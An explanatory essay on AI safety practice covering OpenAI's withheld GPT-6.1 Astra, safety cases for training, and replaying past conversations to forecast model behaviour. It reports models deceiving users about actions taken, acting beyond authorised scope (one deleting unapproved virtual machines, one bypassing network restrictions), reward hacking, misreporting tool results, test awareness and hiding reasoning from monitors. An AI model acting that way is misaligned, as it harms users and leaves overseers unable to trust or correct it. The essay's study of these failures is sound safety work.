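On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for long, complex tasks that it had planned to bring to ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October 2026. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, the model had improved on laziness but fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done.

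The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's description of the two problems. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in that it wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. These reports give no scores, so outsiders can't tell how large the regressions were or what standard OpenAI had set.

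The improvement and the second fault may have the same cause. An agent that gives up less easily will get past more obstacles, including some that its user put there on purpose. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. The refund shop has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the payment tool rejects a card, trying it again is persistence, but trying a different card without asking the customer exceeds the agent's authority. A test suite that counts only completed refunds would reward both actions.

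When OpenAI made its 2025 decision, its testers had only an impression, which conflicted with favourable measurements. For the 2026 decision, they had tests of the behaviours in question, and the new model did worse than the old one. This is some evidence that blocking tests work, although nobody can know how much harm GPT-6.1 Astra would have done. The 2026 decision may also have been easier because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so customers weren't waiting for a capable model.

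OpenAI planned to find the root cause and train the same base model further, with rewards for correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). That was between two and seven weeks after the planned date for GPT-6.1, a modest delay to avoid a bad release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", but the release alone doesn't establish that the earlier faults are gone.

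### Safety cases for training runs

Withholding a model from release protects users, but it doesn't prevent a capable agent from doing damage during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company confirmed the GPT-6.1 decision, proposes that developers produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

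*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It counted fine-tuning as development, so retraining an existing frontier agent would also need a safety case.

OpenAI's guidelines address many of the failures that arise in retraining. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines ask developers to have both AI agents and human reviewers search training environments for flaws, and to penalise attempts to exploit those flaws. The guidelines also ask developers to hide the model's written reasoning from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it. Developers should also track whether the model recognises tests, attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents did.

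*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's summary for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes rules for a dissent report, in which someone from another team looks for holes in the safety case and independently estimates the risk. The training team must respond, and then any of the senior reviewers, who include the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if an urgent alert goes unanswered for too long. If a newly discovered flaw undermines the safety case, every run that relies on that case should be paused.

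The dissent report seems the most useful of these for a smaller company, because it takes only one person's time. If OpenAI had assigned someone to argue against the GPT-4o update, that person might have asked which test would detect flattery.

OpenAI estimated that continuous monitoring of its frontier models adds about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days after an agent in training bypassed network restrictions in September, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports.

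Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who come from safety engineering, criticise how AI researchers have built safety cases so far in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In safety engineering, a safety case begins with the design of a system and continues until the system goes out of use. Much of the AI work instead argues that a finished model is safe because its developer tested it and found nothing wrong. They compare this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development. Tests in which an aircraft doesn't crash are only one part of the evidence. They also warn of "paper safety", in which the safety case becomes a formality.

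The rule for rare events supports safety engineers, who would first try to eliminate a hazard. Suppose the shop wants to claim that its agent will send a refund to a stranger's card in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations. Showing this by testing alone takes 30,000 independent runs without such an error after every round of retraining. The engineers could instead make the live refund tool reject any card other than the one used for the order. This takes an afternoon, and it still works if retraining changes the agent's behavior. Tests then have to cover only what the tool can't prevent, such as a refund to the right card that breaks the thirty-day rule.

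OpenAI's proposal partly addresses this criticism by moving the safety argument earlier, into training. But The Indian Express notes that the guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment, and Feakins and colleagues object to splitting safety cases into separate stages because decisions at one stage affect the others. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) partly connects the stages by requiring a safety review before a model moves from sandboxed research to employee use, and again before public release.

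Zvi doubts that following every guideline would provide a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model, though he considers the guidelines far better than current practice. He would also count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That seems right for retraining in particular, since the attempt shows what training has taught the agent.

A safety case is also more credible if someone outside the company checks it. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models during training and internal use. Apollo will examine, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice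 of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access promised by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

### Reassessment after further training

A safety assessment describes the checkpoint that the assessors tested, and retraining can make the assessment out of date. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets Californian and European law on frontier models. Under the framework, if OpenAI has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its basis for accepting the risks of a model subject to the EU AI Act, it will carry out a new risk assessment and update the model's safety report as appropriate. The framework's first example is a material change in capabilities through further post-training, which includes the kinds of retraining described here.

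For its most capable models, OpenAI will also decide every six months whether the report needs an update. It will consider an update unnecessary if capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer. The second exception could apply often at OpenAI's 2026 pace. That year, the company planned to replace GPT-6 Astra within two months of releasing it.

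A developer has to test a model to know that its capabilities haven't materially changed. Under the framework, OpenAI may run lighter evaluations from time to time when it releases an updated model, but it isn't required to. The framework sensibly treats a single capability test as a lower bound, because the same weights may perform better with better prompts or tools.

The framework also concerns only severe harms, such as an incident that causes more than fifty deaths or a billion dollars of damage, so flattery on the scale of the GPT-4o update would probably not have triggered a reassessment. That same month, OpenAI revised its separate Preparedness Framework to include automated tests that could keep up with models updated without full retraining. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the risks that framework tracks are biological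 and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

In a further proposal, OpenAI's leaders want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December. The thresholds would combine perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with other evaluations. Perplexity is a doubtful trigger for retrained agents. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Reinforcement learning can likewise make an agent much better at using tools without making it better at predicting text.

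The refund agent is far below any of these thresholds, so the shop has to set its own rule for retesting. Software can run the first three gates overnight, so the shop can practically repeat them after every change to the weights, the prompt or the tools. It can then reserve the tests that involve experts or customers for the checkpoints it intends to release.

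## Forecasting behaviour by replaying past conversations

Most pre-release tests use situations that someone wrote or picked, often because they are difficult. These tests can show that a fault is possible, but not how often customers will encounter it. If the new refund agent pays a stranger in three of 100 adversarial tests, the shop doesn't know whether to expect one such payment a day or one a year. Past conversations contain the mix of requests that the agent will face, so the shop could replay them with the new agent and count the payments to strangers.

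In June 2026, OpenAI published a method for forecasting a model's behaviour by replaying past conversations, which it calls deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, tests the method mainly on a chatbot, ChatGPT, and includes a smaller experiment on OpenAI's coding agent. All of this evidence comes from the company that sells the models.

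### The five steps

1. The developers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. The developers add anything important to their list, then freeze the instructions of a grader model for each item on it. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
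5. After release, the same graders score real replies, and the developers compare the two rates.

Suppose a customer once asked for a refund on a forty-five-day-old parcel and the old agent refused. The replay deletes the refusal and lets the new agent answer instead. If the new agent agrees to a refund that policy forbids in 40 of 20,000 replayed conversations, the forecast is that it will do so in 0.2% of future conversations.

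Forecasts of this kind are appealing partly because they can be publicly proven wrong. In the system card for GPT-5.4, the safety report that accompanies the model, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of replies would not violate its harassment policy, which means about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. The rate measured after release was 63 per 100,000.

### How OpenAI tested the forecasts

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of model behaviour, with GPT-5 as the grader. Eleven were forms of harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of delusions. The other nine mostly concerned deception, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done.

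The team made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, but then improved the replay software and registered new ones on 20 April. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary for a general audience, calls the forecasts preregistered and leaves out the update.

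The forecasts were compared with two baselines. One was OpenAI's existing test, which uses challenging prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. This test covers only nine of the harmful-content categories. The other baseline was the assumption that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one.

### Mixed results

Across the three releases, the rates of those nine kinds of content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 on 13 occasions. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the challenging prompts predicted seven. Three of replay's five extra successes concern extremism. No model produced extremist content in response to the challenging prompts, so that test showed no change each time, which Williams and colleagues count as wrong. Extremist content was also very rare in real use, at between 0.1 and 4.6 cases per 100,000 replies,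 so the changes in its rate are based on few cases. When the small changes are included, replay predicted the direction of 20 out of 27, and the challenging prompts predicted 16.

The forecasts were also fairly close to the real rates, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs and a median error of a factor of 1.5. But a high correlation is easy to get here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always a hundred times more common than others. In the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, GPT-5.2's old rates correlate with the real rates almost as well as the forecasts do (about 0.87 compared with about 0.88).

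The main preregistered test asked whether replay beats the assumption of no change. For a forecast p, and K flagged replies among N, each method's loss in a category was

L = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

which is smallest when p equals the rate that occurred. Replay had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. The test gave p = 0.66, which is no evidence that replay is better. A few categories decided the result. The rates are per 100,000 replies:

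| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Presenting as fact what its own reasoning doubts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

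Replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, which is a useful warning for developers. It also predicted that invented facts would halve, but they became more common.

Williams and colleagues stress that replay did better where rates changed a lot, forecasting more accurately than the old rate in eight of 11 such categories. This comparison is partly circular, since a rule that predicts no change is bound to do badly in categories chosen because they changed, and nobody knows before a release which categories those will be.

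Replay also beat the rates estimated from challenging prompts (p = 0.047). However, the team doesn't count this result as confirmatory, because they corrected two errors in the inputs after seeing the outcomes, and both errors had favoured replay.

### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is a form of reward hacking that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. A user who asks for 17% of $2,340 might get the right answer but wrongly think the model had looked something up.

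When the team replayed older conversations with GPT-5.1, the audit found calculator hacking, although nobody had specified what to look for and GPT-5 hadn't behaved that way in the original conversations. Running the audit before release would have warned OpenAI. But this was the only new misbehaviour known from the period, and it was fairly common, so finding it is weak evidence that the audit would catch a rarer one.

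Replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Replay also predicted that the rate would fall sharply from GPT-5.2's, but it tripled.

### Where the error comes from

A forecast can fail because the replay software differs from the real product, or because people start to have different conversations. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own period of use. In that replay, the model and the conversations are the same as in reality, so any remaining gap comes from the software. The total error is then a product:

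forecast / real rate = C × E

C is the replayed rate on GPT-5.2's conversations divided by the replayed rate on GPT-5.4's conversations. E is the replayed rate on GPT-5.4's conversations divided by the real rate. If C is 2 and E is 0.5, the errors cancel and the forecast matches the real rate by luck.

The largest errors came mainly from the software. This is encouraging, because developers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will ask. If the replays had reproduced the real environment perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main fault was generating the replays with a different program from the one that serves ChatGPT, and has since corrected this.

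Replaying the latest conversations can reduce the effect of how conversations change over time. Behaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between models, though OpenAI also changed its standing instructions to the models during those weeks.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares replays by the new model with replays by GPT-5.5. Both models answered the same kind of conversation openings, and OpenAI forecast the relative change in violations. The ratio between the two models is correct even if the software misses half of all violations, as long as it misses the same share for each model. OpenAI used this method to forecast a 40% rise in forbidden sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and judged that low enough for release.

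The replay of GPT-5.6 Sol contained no calculator hacking. Given the forecast for GPT-5.4, that result needs checking against real use. The same document reports that OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the replay software too much. The fifth step makes the method more trustworthy than an ordinary test, so a developer should keep the old software running until it has the outcomes.

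### Replaying an agent's work

A chatbot's reply is only text, but an agent's next turn can include hundreds of tool calls. Developers usually can't restore every outside system to its state on the day of the original conversation. They also can't let an untested model act on live systems, since it might do the damage they are trying to forecast.

OpenAI's answer is to have another language model produce the tool results. It resembles the language-model simulators used for training, but has much more to go on. Williams and colleagues gave the simulator, GPT-5.4, four sources of information:

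- the original trajectory, so that a repeated tool call gets the result it got the first time, including any error
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can actually run commands
- a searchable database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

The study used about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees working with the coding agent Codex, all from cases where the complete code was available. The candidate model was GPT-5.5. To measure realism, another copy of GPT-5.4 saw the opening of each trajectory with a real and a simulated ending, and had to pick the real one. This judge chose the simulated ending in 11.6% of cases when the simulator lacked the extra information, and in 49.5% when the simulator had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

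This result shows that one judge couldn't tell the difference after eight rounds of improvements to the simulator's and judge's instructions, but it doesn't show that an agent misbehaves equally often in both settings. In a more direct check, GPT-5.4 replayed its own traffic and its rates of misbehaviour matched the real ones, though OpenAI describes them as only just within the margin of error. For GPT-5.6 Sol, judged by the same model, the simulated ending won 42% of the time, so the realism may not carry over fully to newer models.

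The best evidence that replay works for agents comes from OpenAI's internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol. Replay indicated that, compared with GPT-5.5, the model would more often take actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. When OpenAI monitored real internal use, it found increases of similar size. In one real case, a user had approved deleting three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it deleted work on three others without asking.

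OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported a replay of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's monitors read the model's reasoning, and OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to write incriminating things there. Some of the fall in flags could therefore be due to the monitors missing misbehaviour.

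Replaying past conversations is easier for the refund shop than for OpenAI because the shop's agent uses five tools and one database. The shop can restore a backup from the day of each conversation and compute the tool results with ordinary code.

### Whether the model notices the test

According to OpenAI, evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. It can make an agent behave better or worse than it otherwise would. An agent might refuse to help a thief only because it suspects that someone is watching, or delete files carelessly because it thinks the task isn't real.

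Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each finished conversation and judged whether it was real or a test. One monitor searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment. Another searched for metagaming, which is reasoning about how the model will be graded or monitored.

| Source of conversations | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
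|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The judge relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. When it mistook real use for a test, the user was often doing homework or trying out the model.

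For a forecast, the match between replay and real use matters more than the low rates. If a real thief's message looks like a test to the refund agent, it will look like one in a replay too, and the agent should respond the same way.

The two reasoning measures count only what a model writes down, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Ordinary tests are also becoming less informative because models may recognise them. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, quotes Apollo Research's view that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests of GPT-6 Astra are not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because the model was so aware of being evaluated. Replaying real conversations avoids most of the signs that reveal a test, though a simulated tool result could introduce new ones.

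### A version for outsiders

Only the developer has the private conversations, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used the public WildChat logs instead. They took about 100,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024, had five OpenAI models write new final replies, and compared the results with private data.

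Replaying the public WildChat logs gave less accurate forecasts than replaying recent private conversations, but more accurate ones than the logs' age would suggest. For the three models in the main paper, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for the private conversations. The WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about its real rate.

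Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Without it, the average error on the deception categories rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. Accuracy fell most for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect without seeing the model's reasoning.

WildChat is much less useful for forecasting agentic behaviour, such as lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for this behaviour than for other categories, which is hard to reconcile with an average factor of 3.6 unless a few extreme cases account for most of the difference. The conversations are also short, and about two-thirds contain no more than two user messages.

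Sheahan and Carroll then compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 of the prompts, using GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply was misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes scenarios, the ranking was almost identical to Petri's. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may be biased towards OpenAI's models. A second judge produced nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

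### What a replay leaves out

A replay stops after the candidate's next turn, so the user never reacts. Williams and colleagues tried simulating more turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. One turn may be enough for a chatbot, but a refund agent could ask a reasonable question in the replayed turn and pay the wrong person two messages later. The openings also come from the old agent's conversations, so if that agent always checked identity first, hardly any replay will start after a skipped check. OpenAI itself argues, in its work on long-running models, that evaluations should match the length of real trajectories.

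The main study also left out a large part of OpenAI's business: ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex, the programming interface that companies use to build their own products, and conversations with attached files. The agent experiment used only OpenAI's employees, who probably give different instructions than customers do.

Grader mistakes matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10 of 100,000 replies, and the grader catches all 10 but also wrongly flags one in 10,000 good replies. The measured rate is then about 20 per 100,000. If a new version halves the real problem, the measured rate falls only to about 15. The check after release can't reveal this error, because the same grader scores both the replayed and the real replies.

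New kinds of misbehaviour are even harder to grade. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI removed each known category from its monitor's instructions and tested whether the monitor could still recognise it. The monitor rated 95% of the serious cases at level 2 or higher on its severity scale of 0 to 4, but fewer than half kept their level 3 rating. Human reviewers mainly read cases at levels 3 and 4, so they could have missed many of the serious ones.

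In these experiments, OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear among a million replays. To measure rarer failures, the shop could replay risky openings more often and correct for it afterwards. If it replays conversations with a failed identity check at 100 times their normal frequency, it would count each payment to a stranger in them as one-hundredth of a case.

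Oversampling can't help with a request that no customer has made yet. If the new refund agent can also change delivery addresses, the old conversations will contain hardly any requests for that, so the shop has to write those tests by hand.
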